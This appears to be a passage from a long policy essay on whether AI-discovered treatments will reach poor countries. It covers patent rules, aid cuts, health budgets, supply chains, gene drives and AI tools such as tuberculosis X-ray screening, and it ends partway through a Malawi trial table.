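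The rule therefore matters little for today's drugs, since chemists are still closely involved in designing them. It could matter much more once powerful AI arrives. If courts held that nobody had invented a drug designed by AI, generic makers could in principle copy it at once.

In practice, generic versions might still be delayed. Many countries stop generic makers from relying on the original company's trial data for several years after approval, whether or not the drug has a patent. In the United States, this protection usually lasts five years for a new chemical drug and 12 for a biological one. Companies could also patent the dose or formulation if people, rather than AI, worked those out. And if investors feared that AI-discovered drugs had no protection, they would be less willing to pay for trials, which would put governments under pressure to change the law.

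### What AI companies have promised

AI companies say much more about curing diseases than about who will be able to buy the cures. Insilico Medicine, Isomorphic Labs and Anthropic do not appear to have made any public, binding commitment to license new drugs to generic makers or to cap prices in poor countries. OpenAI's charitable foundation said in 2025 that it would spend $25 billion on health and on protecting society from AI's risks. The money could pay for a lot of medicine, but this commitment does not require companies that find drugs with OpenAI's models to license them to generic makers or cap their prices.

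A promise from an AI company might have little effect if the company sells its discoveries. Takeda will decide what zasocitinib costs, and Isomorphic Labs has agreements to design drugs for Eli Lilly and Novartis. Protections for patients in poor countries would have to be in the contract when the molecule is sold. The Gates Foundation already sets similar terms, requiring the organizations it funds to make the resulting products affordable and widely available in developing countries.

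The best time to ask for such terms is early, before a company knows how much a drug will earn and while it still needs money or data. Gilead signed its lenacapavir licences before approval, but only after trials had shown that the drug worked, and it excluded the middle-income countries where it hoped to make a profit. An AI company with no drugs on the market has less to lose by promising more, although investors who have just put $5 billion into Isomorphic Labs may disagree.

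## Health workers, clinics, supplies and money

Even when a company sells a drug at cost, somebody has to pay for it, keep it in stock and employ the nurse who gives it. Low-income countries have very little money for this. The World Bank (2025) estimates that governments and donors together spent an average of $17 per person on health there in 2024, less than a third of the $60 it considers the minimum for a basic package of services. Patients also pay a good deal themselves. *Rich countries spend 21 times more per person on healthcare than India* (Basu, 2026) gives WHO figures for spending from all sources, which, adjusted for price differences, was $125 per person in low-income countries and about $7,300 in high-income ones.

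### What a new treatment does to the budget

A country of 10 million people that spends $17 per person on health each year has an annual health budget of $170 million. If 1% of its people need a new treatment, treating them all costs $5 million at $50 per course, or $50 million at $500 per course. The table shows these costs as a share of the whole budget.

| Share of people who need the treatment each year | At $50 each | At $500 each |
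|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 3% |
| 1% | 3% | 29% |
| 10% | 29% | 294% |

These sums leave out the cost of finding and caring for patients, which for tuberculosis is much higher than the cost of the drugs. But a cure can save money later. A $500 cure costs less than six years of a $100-a-year drug, though the health ministry needs the $500 in the first year.

A treatment can be excellent value and still be unaffordable. If the $500 treatment saved one life for every ten people treated, it would cost $5,000 per life saved, close to the figure for GiveWell's recommended charities. The country in the example would still have to give up more than a quarter of its other health care to buy it for 1% of its people.

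The number of new treatments matters as much as their price. Ten $50 treatments, each for a different 1% of the population, would also take 29% of the budget. Budgets are unlikely to grow enough to cover them, since the World Bank's *At a Crossroads* (2025) projects that combined government and donor spending will fall in 80% of low-income countries by 2030.

### The aid cuts of 2025 and 2026

Aid made up 32% of health spending in low-income countries in 2023, according to WHO's *From Surge to Slowdown* (2025). In nearly 70% of those countries, it exceeded what the government spent on health. WHO calculates that if the low-income countries most reliant on aid lost 40% of it, their governments would, on average, have to more than double their health spending to replace it.

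The actual cuts have been smaller than that overall. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) estimates that health aid fell by 12% in 2025 and another 5% in 2026, or about 16% in total. Think Global Health's *The State of Global Health Funding* (2026) reports that the largest cut in 2026 was Britain's, at $891 million or 37%, followed by a further American cut of $668 million. IHME had first estimated a 21% fall for 2025, as Think Global Health (2025) reported in August of that year. HIV programmes lost more than most. KFF's *Donor Government Funding for HIV Drops by $2.1 Billion in 2025* (2026) reports that donor governments' HIV funding fell by 25%.

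Most of the closures followed the Trump administration's decision to dissolve USAID, the American aid agency. In March 2025 the administration said it had cancelled 83% of the agency's programmes. It has since offered health aid through agreements with individual governments. *Controversy, Secrecy And Suffering After Year One* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that 35 countries have signed. Ghana, Zimbabwe and Namibia refused, mainly because the United States wanted sensitive health data. South Africa, which has more people with HIV than any other country, gets no further aid.

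Measurements of the harm are patchy. When WHO surveyed 108 of its country offices in March and April 2025, about 70% reported disrupted health services. An expert quoted by Cullinan says that HIV testing is down, fewer children with HIV are getting treatment, and community prevention work has been severely cut. Tuberculosis services seem to have been less affected. ABC News' *What to know about USAID* (2026), an Associated Press report, says that mothers and babies died in Nepal after programmes providing food and prenatal care ended, and that children died in Myanmar, Nigeria and Somalia after cuts to food and nutrition programmes. The American government maintains that closing USAID has caused no deaths.

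The cuts also made their effects harder to measure. Many of the workers who recorded deaths lost their jobs. The United States stopped paying for the Demographic and Health Surveys, one of the main sources of coverage figures for poor countries, and as of December 2026 it had still not released its HIV data, according to Think Global Health's *World AIDS Day*.

Estimates of total deaths therefore come from models. *Update on Lives Lost from USAID Cuts* (Kenny and Sandefur, 2025) multiplies the fall in American spending by estimates of how many lives each dollar saved. The result is 500,000 to 1 million deaths based on money paid out, and 670,000 to 1.6 million based on money committed. A *Lancet* study estimates that USAID prevented 91 million deaths in the first two decades of this century, and projects that the cuts will cause more than 14 million extra deaths by 2030.

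The lower estimates are easier to defend. The *Lancet* study compared countries that received more and less American money, but other donors often worked in the same places, so its estimate for USAID may include some of their results. Kenny and Sandefur's method assumes that the cancelled programmes saved as many lives per dollar as the average programme. There would be fewer deaths than they estimate if officials cut the least useful programmes first, and more if the sudden stop left paid-for drugs in warehouses.

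Some governments have put more of their own money into health. IHME finds that 49 of 54 African countries have raised their health spending. Nigeria added $200 million to its health budget in 2025, and Ghana lifted a cap on the tax money going to its national health insurance. In low-income countries, government health spending per person grew by an average of 8% a year between 2024 and 2026, but total health spending per person still fell by 3% a year. If a government spends $7 per person and donors spend $10, an 8% rise in government spending adds 56 cents, enough to replace a 5.6% cut in aid.

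Development banks have also increased their health funding, but much of it is loans. *Development Banks To Become 'Major Funding Source' As Aid Recedes* (Sassmannshausen, 2026) reports warnings that countries are replacing grants with debt on largely undisclosed terms.

### Staff and tests

WHO projects that the world will be short of about 11 million health workers by 2030, mostly in low- and lower-middle-income countries. Its African region had about 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives per 1,000 people in 2018, roughly a third of the 4.45 that WHO considers necessary. Yet in countries such as Ghana and Kenya, thousands of trained nurses have been unemployed because the government could not afford to hire them. Training more nurses would not fix the shortage in those places, because it is mainly caused by a lack of money for wages.

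Even where health workers are scarce, some clinics are not overwhelmed. Roxanne Kovacs and Mylene Lagarde sent standardized patients to clinics in rural Senegal and found that most health workers had light workloads and that care was no worse on busy days. Clinics like these could probably give a new treatment to many more patients without hiring anyone, though their staff might not give it correctly.

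Diagnostic tests are scarcer than staff. The *Lancet* Commission on diagnostics estimated in 2021 that 47% of the world's people have little or no access to them. In low- and lower-middle-income countries, only about 19% of people could get the simplest tests at their local clinic, excluding tests for HIV and malaria, which donors have paid for. This shortage matters a great deal for AI-discovered treatments aimed at a particular gene or type of tumour, because doctors cannot prescribe them without laboratory tests.

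### How clinics run out of drugs

MyJoyOnline reports that only 7 of 25 low-income countries (28%) said the blood pressure drugs WHO recommends are generally available, compared with 93% of high-income countries. All of these drugs are old, and most are very cheap.

Shortages often begin with a bad forecast. Officials usually estimate next year's needs from what clinics handed out last year. Suppose a clinic needs 100 courses of a drug a month but had none for four months. Its records show 800 courses for the year, although patients needed 1,200. If an official orders 800 for the next year, the clinic will run short again. A new drug has no records, so officials have to guess, and may order too little or so much that some of it expires.

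Slow procurement makes these errors worse. If delivery takes three months, the same clinic has to reorder while it still has 300 courses left. If the malaria season then doubles use to 200 a month, the stock lasts six weeks and the clinic has nothing for the next six. It could hold a larger reserve, but that would tie up money, and more of the stock would expire.

Some drug shortages are cheap to fix. In a randomized experiment in Zambia, some districts got an extra planner to manage drug orders. Other districts got a planner and also stopped keeping their own stock. The national warehouse packed each clinic's order, and the district only passed it on. Shortages fell sharply in the second group and much less in the first. The drugs were already in the country, but many had been stuck in district stores.

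Before any of this, each country has to approve the drug. A company with American or European approval usually has to apply again in every African country, with different forms, separate fees and sometimes another inspection of the same factory. Vincent Ahonkhai and colleagues found in 2016 that four to seven years typically passed between a company's first application in a rich country and approval in sub-Saharan Africa. A company may decide not to apply in a small market.

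National regulators do some useful work that foreign regulators don't, such as checking that a drug stays stable in the local heat and looking for fake drugs. But they rarely need to repeat the review of the clinical trials. Under one WHO scheme, a regulator receives WHO's full assessment of a product in confidence and aims to decide within 90 days. Zambia's quick launch of lenacapavir suggests that the old delays can be avoided when companies, donors and regulators prepare together.

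### Deaths from poor care and from no care

More money, staff and drugs would bring more people into clinics, but many patients who already get there die of treatable conditions. *High-quality health systems in the Sustainable Development Goals era* (Kruk, Gage and colleagues, 2018), the report of the *Lancet Global Health* Commission on quality, found that mothers and children in poorer countries receive less than half of the recommended care in a typical visit. *Mortality due to low-quality health systems in the universal health coverage era* (Kruk, Gage and colleagues, 2018) attributed an estimated 5.0 million deaths in 137 low- and middle-income countries in 2016 to poor-quality care, and 3.6 million to people not using care at all.

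The researchers took 61 conditions that health care can treat, and compared the share of patients who die in each country with the share who die in 23 rich countries with good health systems. They first removed cases that public health measures could have prevented. They then divided the remaining excess deaths according to how many people use care. In simplified form,

$$\text{deaths from poor care} = N\,[\,c - u\,r - (1-u)\,n\,]$$

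where $N$ is the number of cases, $c$ is the country's death rate among people with the condition, $u$ is the share who use care, $r$ is the death rate in the rich countries, and $n$ is the assumed death rate among people who get no care.

Suppose 1,000 people have a disease and 100 die, but only 20 would have died in the rich countries, so there are 80 excess deaths. Suppose also that 600 of the 1,000 use care, and that the death rate without care is 12%. If those 600 were treated as well as patients in the rich countries, 12 of them would die, as would 48 of the 400 who don't use care. Total deaths would fall from 100 to 60, so poor care accounts for 40 of the excess deaths and lack of care for the other 40.

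The split is much less certain than the total. Nobody records the death rate among people who get no care, so the researchers used a high death rate from the same region. Some of the figures on use of care came from surveys in 2002–03, and others were estimates for countries with no data. For chronic diseases, they counted anyone who had visited a health facility in the past year as using care. So a man who went to a clinic with a sprained ankle and later died of a heart attack could count as a victim of poor care. This probably inflates the study's estimate that poor-quality care caused 84% of the excess deaths from heart disease and stroke.

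Poor care still caused more deaths than lack of care under every other assumption Kruk and colleagues tested. When they used the best middle-income countries as the standard, which is more realistic for poor countries, poor care caused 3.2 million deaths and lack of care caused 2.4 million. The pattern was weaker in the poorest regions. In West Africa, 56% of the excess deaths were among people who did not use care.

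"Poor quality" here includes clinicians' mistakes, but also clinics with no drugs in stock and patients who stop coming back. The study therefore does not show how many people would live if clinicians did what they knew to be right. But its results do mean that a new drug and the patients who need it can both reach a clinic without deaths falling very much.

### High blood pressure in rich and poor countries

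High blood pressure causes heart attacks and strokes, and generic pills that lower it can cost only a few dollars a year. WHO's *Uncontrolled high blood pressure puts over a billion people at risk* (2025) estimates that 1.4 billion people had it in 2024 and just over one in five of them had it under control. According to The Daily Star, fewer than 20% of people with high blood pressure have it under control in 99 of the 195 countries with data.

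Poverty explains only part of this. The United States spends more per person on health than any other country, yet Paul Muntner and colleagues found that 44% of its adults with high blood pressure had it below the usual threshold of 140/90 in 2017–18, down from 54% four years earlier. South Korea, which spends far less, reached 59% in 2022 after making the drugs cheap and limiting what patients pay.

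Many people with high blood pressure, like many with hepatitis C, feel well and don't know they have it. Those who do know must take pills for the rest of their lives. A better pill would not help much, since most people who take the existing ones properly already benefit. This record suggests that AI-discovered preventive drugs may have limited benefits, even in countries that can easily afford them.

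Good organization can quickly bring more people's blood pressure under control. In some regions of Bangladesh, the share of people with controlled blood pressure rose from 15% to 56% between 2019 and 2025, after the government included treatment in its basic health services. That is almost 7 percentage points a year, fast enough to reach half of patients within a decade. However, these are selected regions, and the drugs were decades old.

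### How fast a health system can grow

Rwanda is the usual example of a country that built a health system quickly. The 1994 genocide killed or drove away many of its health workers. In the following decade the government expanded health insurance, put community health workers in every village and began paying clinics partly by results.

| | 2005 | 2014–15 |
|---|---|---|
| Births in a health facility | 28% | 91% |
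| Deaths before age five, per 1,000 births | 152 | 50 |

Few countries have cut child mortality so fast. Ethiopia, a much larger country, trained more than 30,000 community health workers in about five years, so large countries can expand their health workforce quickly too. This is good evidence that health systems can improve within a generation.

Rwanda's gains had several causes, including economic growth, bednets, new vaccines and recovery from war. Its government also had unusually firm control over local officials. Even there, moving births into clinics did not guarantee better care. Amalavoyal Chari and Edward Okeke found that the payments to clinics increased births in health facilities but had no detectable effect on newborn survival.

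Donors paid for much of Rwanda's expansion, and other poor countries would need similar help. Gheorghe, Demeshko and Baker (2026), in *It's Time for Health Aid to Refocus on the Poorest Countries*, point out that low-income countries received nearly 70% of health aid in the early 2000s and now receive less than 40%. The share fell partly because India, Nigeria and Kenya grew richer and left the group. If donors returned to 70%, today's low-income countries would get nearly 50% more aid than they did before the cuts, even though the total is now smaller. But middle-income countries, where many of the world's poorest patients live, would then get less.

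## Whether easier-to-deliver treatments avoid the problem

Health systems in poor countries take many years to build, but AI might design treatments that need very little from them, such as a one-dose malaria vaccine. Amodei writes that releasing altered mosquitoes to spread through the wild population would require "one or a few centralized actions", whereas most campaigns have to treat millions of people one by one.

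### What makes a treatment easy to deliver

A treatment is easier to deliver if it takes few doses, needs no diagnosis or refrigeration, requires little skill to give and has an effect people can see. It also helps if the treatment protects people who never receive it. The table applies simplified versions of these tests to seven products.

| Treatment | Doses | Diagnosis or test first? | Cold storage? | Effect people can see? | Skill needed | Protects others? |
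|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox vaccine | 1 | No | Not for weeks at a time | Yes, a scar | Very little | Yes |
| Oral polio vaccine | Several | No | Yes | No | Almost none | Yes |
| HPV vaccine | 1 or 2 | No | Yes | No | Giving an injection | Yes |
| Malaria vaccines | 4 | No | Yes | No | Giving an injection | Very little |
| Lenacapavir, to prevent HIV | 2 a year | Yes | No | No | Giving an injection | Yes |
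| Gene-drive mosquitoes | None per person | No | No | Perhaps fewer mosquitoes | Specialists, at release | Yes |
| Casgevy, for sickle-cell disease | 1 | Yes | Yes, deep-frozen cells | Yes, pain attacks stop | A transplant hospital | No |

Protecting other people can make up for a good deal of poor delivery. If each infected person would infect $R_0$ others in a population with no immunity, the infection dies out once the share of immune people exceeds

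$$1 - \frac{1}{R_0}$$

For smallpox, $R_0$ was about 5, so immunity in 80% of people would have protected everyone, whereas a pill that prevents heart attacks protects only the people who take it. But the 80% figure assumes that people without immunity are spread evenly, and in practice they tend to live near each other.

### Smallpox, polio and guinea worm

The smallpox vaccine was about as easy to deliver as a vaccine can be. The freeze-dried version lasted a month in tropical heat, one dose was enough, and a villager could learn to use the forked needle in minutes. The disease was also easy to track, because almost everyone who caught it developed a rash and no animal carried it.

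Mass vaccination failed to stop smallpox in some crowded countries. In eastern Nigeria in the late 1960s, a team short of vaccine looked for outbreaks and vaccinated the people around each one. Transmission stopped with fewer than half of the population vaccinated. India later sent more than 100,000 workers to search about 100 million homes, and paid rewards to people who reported cases. The last natural case, in Somalia in 1977, came ten years after WHO stepped up its campaign, but about 180 years after the first vaccine. Eradication still required the vaccine, but searching for outbreaks made it possible without the 80% coverage that the formula requires.

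Polio is harder to track. Only about one infection in 200 causes paralysis, so the virus can circulate for months before anyone notices. The oral vaccine costs well under a dollar and volunteers can give it, but children need several doses. When governments set out in 1988 to eradicate polio by 2000, it was paralysing about 350,000 people a year. Herriman (2026), in *Polio cases rise in Afghanistan*, counts 52 wild cases in 2025. The Sentinel's *World Polio Day 2026* (2026) reports that there had already been 48 by late October 2026.

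Of these, 42 were in Afghanistan, twice its total for all of 2025, as Xinhua's *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026) reports. Afghan officials blame the return of refugees from Pakistan, but the Taliban have also restricted house-to-house vaccination. Pakistan had six cases by early October, down from 31 in 2025. It had run four nationwide vaccination campaigns in 2026 that reached more than 45 million children, according to Xinhua's *Pakistan reports 6th polio case of 2026* (2026).

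The polio campaign has failed only in that it has not eradicated the disease. The vaccine has prevented more than 99% of the paralysis it could have prevented, although this figure leaves out outbreaks that begin when the weakened virus in the vaccine drops regains its strength. The campaign has also needed nearly four decades of repeated visits.

Guinea worm has almost disappeared without any drug or vaccine. People catch it by drinking pond water that contains larvae, and about a year later a worm up to a metre long emerges through the skin. Village volunteers taught people to strain water through cloth and kept patients out of ponds, while health workers treated the water to kill the larvae. Human cases fell from about 3.5 million in 1986 to 10 in 2025 (Carter Center, *Guinea Worm Disease Reaches All-Time Low*, 2026). This supports the delivery-first view. But the worm also infects hundreds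 of animals a year, mostly dogs, and a drug or vaccine for them might help eradicate it.

Some drugs can be given without diagnosing each person first. Volunteers give pills for river blindness and several other tropical diseases to whole villages once or twice a year, often using a marked stick to choose the dose by height. Drug companies donate most of the pills. By June 2026, 63 countries had eliminated at least one neglected tropical disease, up from 42 at the end of 2020, according to WHO's *Progress against neglected tropical diseases requires sustained action* (2026). Many of these countries are poor. This approach works only for drugs safe enough to give to healthy people, which rules out most cancer drugs.

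### Fewer doses and longer protection

The HPV vaccine became easier to deliver through a change in its schedule, with no change to the vaccine itself. Its makers first sold it as a three-dose course. In a Kenyan trial, researchers gave 2,275 young women either one dose of it or a different vaccine. The single dose prevented 97.5% of new infections with the two most dangerous types of the virus over 18 months. WHO accepted a one-dose schedule in 2022. The vaccine had been on sale for 16 years by then, so girls could have had the easier schedule much earlier if someone had run the trial sooner.

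The existing malaria vaccines are further from the ideal. RTS,S and the newer, cheaper R21 both take four doses, the last about a year after the third, when parents have few other reasons to visit a vaccination clinic. If 80% of children came for the first dose, and 80% of the children who got each dose returned for the next, 41% would get all four, compared with 80% for a single-dose vaccine.

RTS,S is also only moderately effective, preventing about 36% of malaria cases over four years in its main trial. Yet when Ghana, Kenya and Malawi introduced it in selected areas from 2019, deaths from all causes except injury fell by about 13% among children old enough to receive it, a large effect given that many children missed the fourth dose. A later study also found that the vaccine saves lives and reduces hospital stays (Gavi's *Malaria*). RTS,S took more than 30 years to get from the first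 laboratory work to WHO's recommendation in 2021, and faster discovery and testing could have shortened that time.

Long-acting injections help people who would not keep taking pills. In a trial of lenacapavir among young women in South Africa and Uganda, none of the 2,134 who received the twice-yearly injections caught HIV, compared with 16 of the 1,068 who received Truvada, an older daily pill. Truvada works very well when people take it, but blood tests showed that most of the women given it did not take it regularly.

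Who gives an injection also affects whether people keep using it. In a trial of a three-month contraceptive in Malawi, 73% of women who learned to inject themselves were still using it after a year, compared with 45% of those who had to return to a health worker.

Several companies are working on similar injections for high blood pressure. WHO estimated that in 2019, 54% of adults with high blood pressure had been diagnosed and 21% had it under control. An injection that worked for every diagnosed patient could raise the controlled share from 21% to 54%, but the other 46% would still need a diagnosis before they could benefit.

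### Mosquitoes infected with Wolbachia

*Wolbachia* is a bacterium that lives inside many insects. The dengue virus grows poorly in *Aedes aegypti*, the mosquito that carries it, when researchers infect the mosquito with *Wolbachia*. Infected mothers pass the bacterium to their young. An uninfected female's eggs do not hatch if she mates with an infected male, but infected females can breed with any male, so the bacterium spreads.

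Suppose a share $p$ of mosquitoes is infected, and infection reduces the number of eggs a female lays by a share $s$. An uninfected female loses her eggs whenever she meets an infected male, so on average she has $1-p$ times the normal number of young, while an infected female has $1-s$ times. The infection spreads if

$$p > s$$

If $s$ is 20% and releases bring the infected share of mosquitoes to 30%, that share will rise to about 33% in the next generation and keep rising. If releases bring it to only 10%, the infection will die out. A health service has to release enough mosquitoes to pass the threshold, but can then stop.

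Scientists tested this in the Indonesian city of Yogyakarta. They divided an area of about 310,000 people into 24 districts and chose 12 at random for mosquito releases. Every two weeks for several months, they set out containers of infected mosquito eggs, many of them in people's yards. They then tested patients who came to local clinics with a fever. In the treated districts, 67 of 2,905 patients (2.3%) had dengue, compared with 318 of 3,401 (9.4%) in the others. They calculated that the mosquitoes prevented 77% of dengue cases and 86% of hospital stays. The real effect may be larger, because people and mosquitoes moved between districts.

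This is strong evidence that a treatment can protect people who do nothing to obtain it. But the use of *Wolbachia* has spread slowly. The first releases were in Australia in 2011, and by 2025 the World Mosquito Program, the non-profit behind the Yogyakarta trial, had covered fewer than 20 million of the billions of people at risk of dengue. Each city needs a supply of mosquitoes, release teams and the consent of residents. The bacterium is also hard to establish in the mosquitoes that carry malaria.

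Some programmes release only infected males, so that wild females that mate with them lay eggs that don't hatch. Think Global Health's *As Malaria Spreads, Africa Needs Data on Gene-Edited Mosquitos* describes the release of 600,000 such males around Washington, DC. This method reduces the number of mosquitoes, but the releases have to continue to keep numbers down.

### Gene drives

An animal normally passes each of its two copies of a gene to half of its young. A gene drive is a piece of DNA that cuts the matching chromosome, and when the cell repairs the cut, it copies the drive into the gap. The animal then has two copies of the drive and passes it to nearly all its young.

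If a share $q$ of the gene copies in a population carries a perfect drive, a parent can pass on an ordinary copy only if both of its own are ordinary. The next generation's share, $q'$, is therefore given by

$$1-q' = (1-q)^2$$

A gene drive that starts at 1% reaches about 92% after eight generations, which takes mosquitoes roughly a year or less. An ordinary gene with no advantage would stay at around 1%. Real drives would spread more slowly, because they often harm the mosquitoes that inherit them and because mosquitoes have to carry them from village to village.

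One type of gene drive makes female mosquitoes sterile so that the population collapses, and another stops mosquitoes from transmitting the malaria parasite. Saey (2022), in *Who decides whether to use gene drives against malaria-carrying mosquitoes?*, reports that a drive of the first type wiped out caged populations in 8 to 12 generations. According to MIT Technology Review's *The Extinction Invention*, an ordinary malaria campaign needs nets, drugs and functioning governments, while a gene drive needs "only a bucket full of mosquitoes".

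Gene drives would have to target several mosquito species. Four species carry most of Africa's malaria, and a drive against one does little where another does most of the biting. Mosquitoes can also evolve resistance to a drive, as they have to insecticides. Nobody has yet released gene-drive mosquitoes in the wild. Target Malaria, the best-known research group, hopes to begin field trials in an African country by 2030 (Target Malaria's *Common questions about gene drive, answered* (2026)). If powerful AI had arrived in 2026, a 2030 start would leave about six years of Amodei's decade for the trials, the political decisions and the spread of the drive.

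Winning political support for genetically modified mosquitoes may take longer than developing them. In July 2025 Burkina Faso's biosafety and environment agencies allowed Target Malaria to release mosquitoes that were genetically modified but carried no gene drive. An ethics committee and the local villages had also agreed. On 11 August the team released about 16,000 males that father mostly sons (Kupferschmidt, 2025, *After ‘humiliating’ raid, Burkina Faso halts ‘gene drive’ project to fight malaria*). A week later the authorities ordered the team to stop, and on 22 August the government ended the whole project, which had been running since 2012 (Target Malaria, 2025). The research ministry sealed the laboratories and ordered the destruction of the remaining samples (APA News, *Burkina Faso ends flagship malaria project*).

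Burkina Faso continued to fight malaria by other means, and its reported malaria deaths fell by 44% between 2024 and 2025, from about 3,500 to just under 2,000, according to allAfrica's *Burkina Faso Records Dramatic Drop in Malaria Burden* (2026). Reported figures miss many deaths, and a single year's change may reflect the weather, but gene drives cannot have contributed to the fall.

Plans for gene drives vary elsewhere in Africa. Gen-ethisches Netzwerk's *Neocolonial Experiment* notes that Mali has left Target Malaria's project for unclear reasons. Uganda's team works with modified mosquitoes that have no gene drive and currently plans no releases. Equatorial Guinea is considering gene drives with help from the University of California. Tanzania is the most enthusiastic. Its president has praised the research, and scientists there have bred mosquitoes that block malaria parasites and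 could carry a drive. Target Malaria said in March 2026 that no African laboratory held gene-drive mosquitoes. It presumably didn't count the Tanzanian strain because that strain cannot spread its genes without an added enzyme.

Third World Network, which campaigns on behalf of developing countries, objects that nobody can withdraw a gene drive that goes wrong, and that mosquitoes will almost inevitably carry it into countries that never agreed to it. International guidance on assessing the risks is voluntary. *Mosquitoes are a choice* (Rosen, 2026) argues that the technology to eradicate mosquito-borne disease already exists and people only need the courage to use it. That overstates the case for gene drives, which have worked only in cages and large enclosures. But delay also does harm, since malaria killed an estimated 610,000 people in 2024.

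A gene drive replaces thousands of delivery problems with one political decision. It might protect nearly everyone in a region, but if one government refuses, it might protect no one there.

### Treatments that need a hospital

AI may also produce treatments that are harder to deliver than pills. Casgevy, the first approved medicine to use CRISPR, treats sickle-cell disease, an inherited disorder in which misshapen red blood cells block blood vessels and cause severe pain. In its main trial, 29 of 31 patients had no severe pain attacks for at least a year.

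To get this result, doctors collect a patient's stem cells, often over several sessions, and send them to a factory that edits them. Some months later, the patient has strong chemotherapy to clear the bone marrow, receives the edited cells and spends about a month in hospital. The chemotherapy can cause infertility. In the United States, the product alone costs $2.2 million. In low-income countries, governments and donors together spend that much on health for about 130,000 people in a year. By autumn 2025, nearly two years after the first approval, only a few dozen people had received the treatment outside trials. About 8 million people have the disease, most of them in sub-Saharan Africa.

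Many of those patients lack much simpler care. A cheap test can identify the disease at birth, penicillin prevents deadly infections in small children, and hydroxyurea, a daily pill, reduces the pain attacks. For now, getting the test and these drugs to African children would save far more lives than a cheaper Casgevy.

Prices can fall, as with a cancer treatment made from patients' own immune cells that an Indian company sells for roughly a tenth of the American price, though it still requires a specialist hospital. Editing cells inside the body would be a bigger change. In an early trial in 2025, a single infusion of a CRISPR treatment roughly halved "bad" cholesterol at the highest dose. If this proves safe, it could replace a lifetime of daily pills. But only 15 people took part and the edit is permanent, so regulators will want years of follow-up before doctors offer it to healthy people.

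### Which kind AI companies have reason to make

Some traits that make treatments easier to deliver are also profitable. Patients in rich countries prefer pills to drips and two injections a year to a daily tablet, so companies will pursue those improvements anyway, and poor countries can benefit later.

Rich customers have little reason to pay for other traits. An American clinic has a refrigerator, so it gains hardly anything from a vaccine that survives at 40°C. Buyers also usually won't pay more for a vaccine that protects their neighbours as well. The meningitis vaccine MenAfriVac could spend four days outside a refrigerator because its funders wanted a vaccine for Africa. GSK developed the tuberculosis vaccine M72/AS01E but licensed it to a Gates Foundation institute before the last and most expensive trial.

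Curing people quickly can also shrink a company's market. Gilead's hepatitis C sales fell from about $19 billion in 2015 to under $4 billion in 2018, partly because rival drugs forced prices down and partly because many of its customers had been cured. Gilead still made a great deal of money, so cures can be profitable. But an investor choosing between a one-dose malaria vaccine and a weekly obesity injection would readily choose the injection.

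A gene drive has almost no commercial market because nobody can charge each person it protects. Target Malaria's core funding comes from the Gates Foundation and Coefficient Giving, another large donor. Isomorphic Labs, by contrast, has chosen diseases with wealthy markets.

AI could weaken this bias if charities and public laboratories use it to design treatments themselves. They could require from the start that a treatment work in one dose, remain stable in heat and cost little to manufacture, and have an AI system search for candidates that meet those requirements. They would still have to pay for the trials, since even a free design for a one-dose malaria vaccine would need testing in thousands of children.

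## Whether AI can improve delivery itself

AI might help deliver treatments as well as discover them. Bill Gates said in Rwanda in July 2026 that AI could speed up progress against malaria, tuberculosis, HIV and malnutrition, but that its greatest impact would come from better delivery of care (allAfrica, *Bill Gates Urges Early AI Rollout in Africa to Narrow Health Gap*, 2026). If he is right, the slow adoption of older treatments is too pessimistic a guide to how AI breakthroughs will spread, because the clinics that were slow to adopt those treatments had no AI to help them.

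### The argument from scarce expertise

People who think AI can improve delivery start from the shortage of skilled staff. OpenAI's *Horizon 1000* (2026) puts sub-Saharan Africa's shortfall at about 5.6 million health workers, and iAfrica reports that Gates told Reuters some countries have one doctor for every 50,000 people. Training a doctor takes years and copying software costs almost nothing, so a nurse in a remote clinic could have something close to a specialist's advice long before her country trains enough specialists. Peter Sands of the Global Fund applies the same reasoning to tuberculosis, since software can read a chest X-ray where there is no radiologist.

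AI companies add that their models can already do much more for patients than clinics use them for. OpenAI calls this the "model-implementation gap", which is roughly a know-do gap for AI. Gates doubts that the market will close it in poor countries. allAfrica's *Gates Foundation Commits U.S.$1 Billion to Help Build and Deliver Equitable AI* (2026) reports that he expects companies to build the best tools first for those who can pay, so he wants donors and governments to step in early.

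### Money promised and clinics reached

In January 2026 OpenAI and the Gates Foundation launched Horizon1000, which aims to bring AI tools to 1,000 African primary care clinics and the communities around them by 2028. They committed $50 million in funding, technology and technical support, or $50,000 per clinic. The tools are meant to help health workers follow complicated guidelines and spend less time on paperwork. *Gates and OpenAI Team Up to Pilot AI Solutions* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that the project will start in Rwanda and then expand to Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria.

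A thousand clinics would be about 1% of the public health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa. Joseph Maina and colleagues counted nearly 99,000 of these facilities in 2019. Six months after the launch, allAfrica's *What Major Projects Are Funded By Bill Gates in Rwanda?* (2026) still described the 1,000 clinics as a plan. Neither partner appears to have said how many clinics now use the tools.

Anthropic and the Gates Foundation announced a larger partnership in May 2026, worth $200 million over four years. The foundation provides grants and designs the programmes, while Anthropic provides staff time and free use of its Claude models, according to Quartz (2026). Health gets the largest share, but the partnership also covers education and employment, partly in the United States. Anthropic says it will help health ministries decide where to send staff, manage supplies and detect outbreaks, and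 will improve the forecasts that determine where malaria and tuberculosis treatments go. Some of the health work is discovery, such as screening possible polio vaccines. Most of this is still planned, and Anthropic does not appear to have reported any results for patients.

In September the Gates Foundation went further and promised at least $1 billion for AI over two years. About 40% of this, or $200 million a year, is for health, including drug discovery. Britain's cut to health aid in 2026 was more than four times that annual amount. The foundation's chief executive, Mark Suzman, accepts that AI cannot make up for government cuts (Bishop, 2026, *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health*).

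### Software that reads chest X-rays

Tuberculosis screening is the most established use of AI in poor countries. AI software scores each chest X-ray by how likely the person is to have tuberculosis. Health officials choose a cut-off, and people who score above it have a sputum test. Since 2021 WHO has recommended such software as an alternative to a human reader for people aged 15 and over.

Zhi Zhen Qin and colleagues tried five of these products on X-rays of almost 24,000 people in Dhaka, Bangladesh. All five did better than the three local radiologists. When the researchers set the best one to catch 90% of people with tuberculosis, it cleared about 74% of those without it. Suppose a team screens 1,000 villagers, of whom 20 have the disease. The software would flag 18 of the 20 and about 255 of the others, so the team would need about 273 sputum tests instead of 1,000 and would miss two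 patients.

Finding patients helps only if they start treatment. Peter MacPherson and colleagues tested this at a clinic in Malawi by randomly assigning 1,462 adults with a cough to one of three groups.

| Group | Started tuberculosis treatment within 56 days | Typical wait for treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Usual care | 1.1% | 11 days |
| HIV testing | 1.6% | 6 days |
| HIV testing and a chest X-ray read by software | 3.0% | 1 day |

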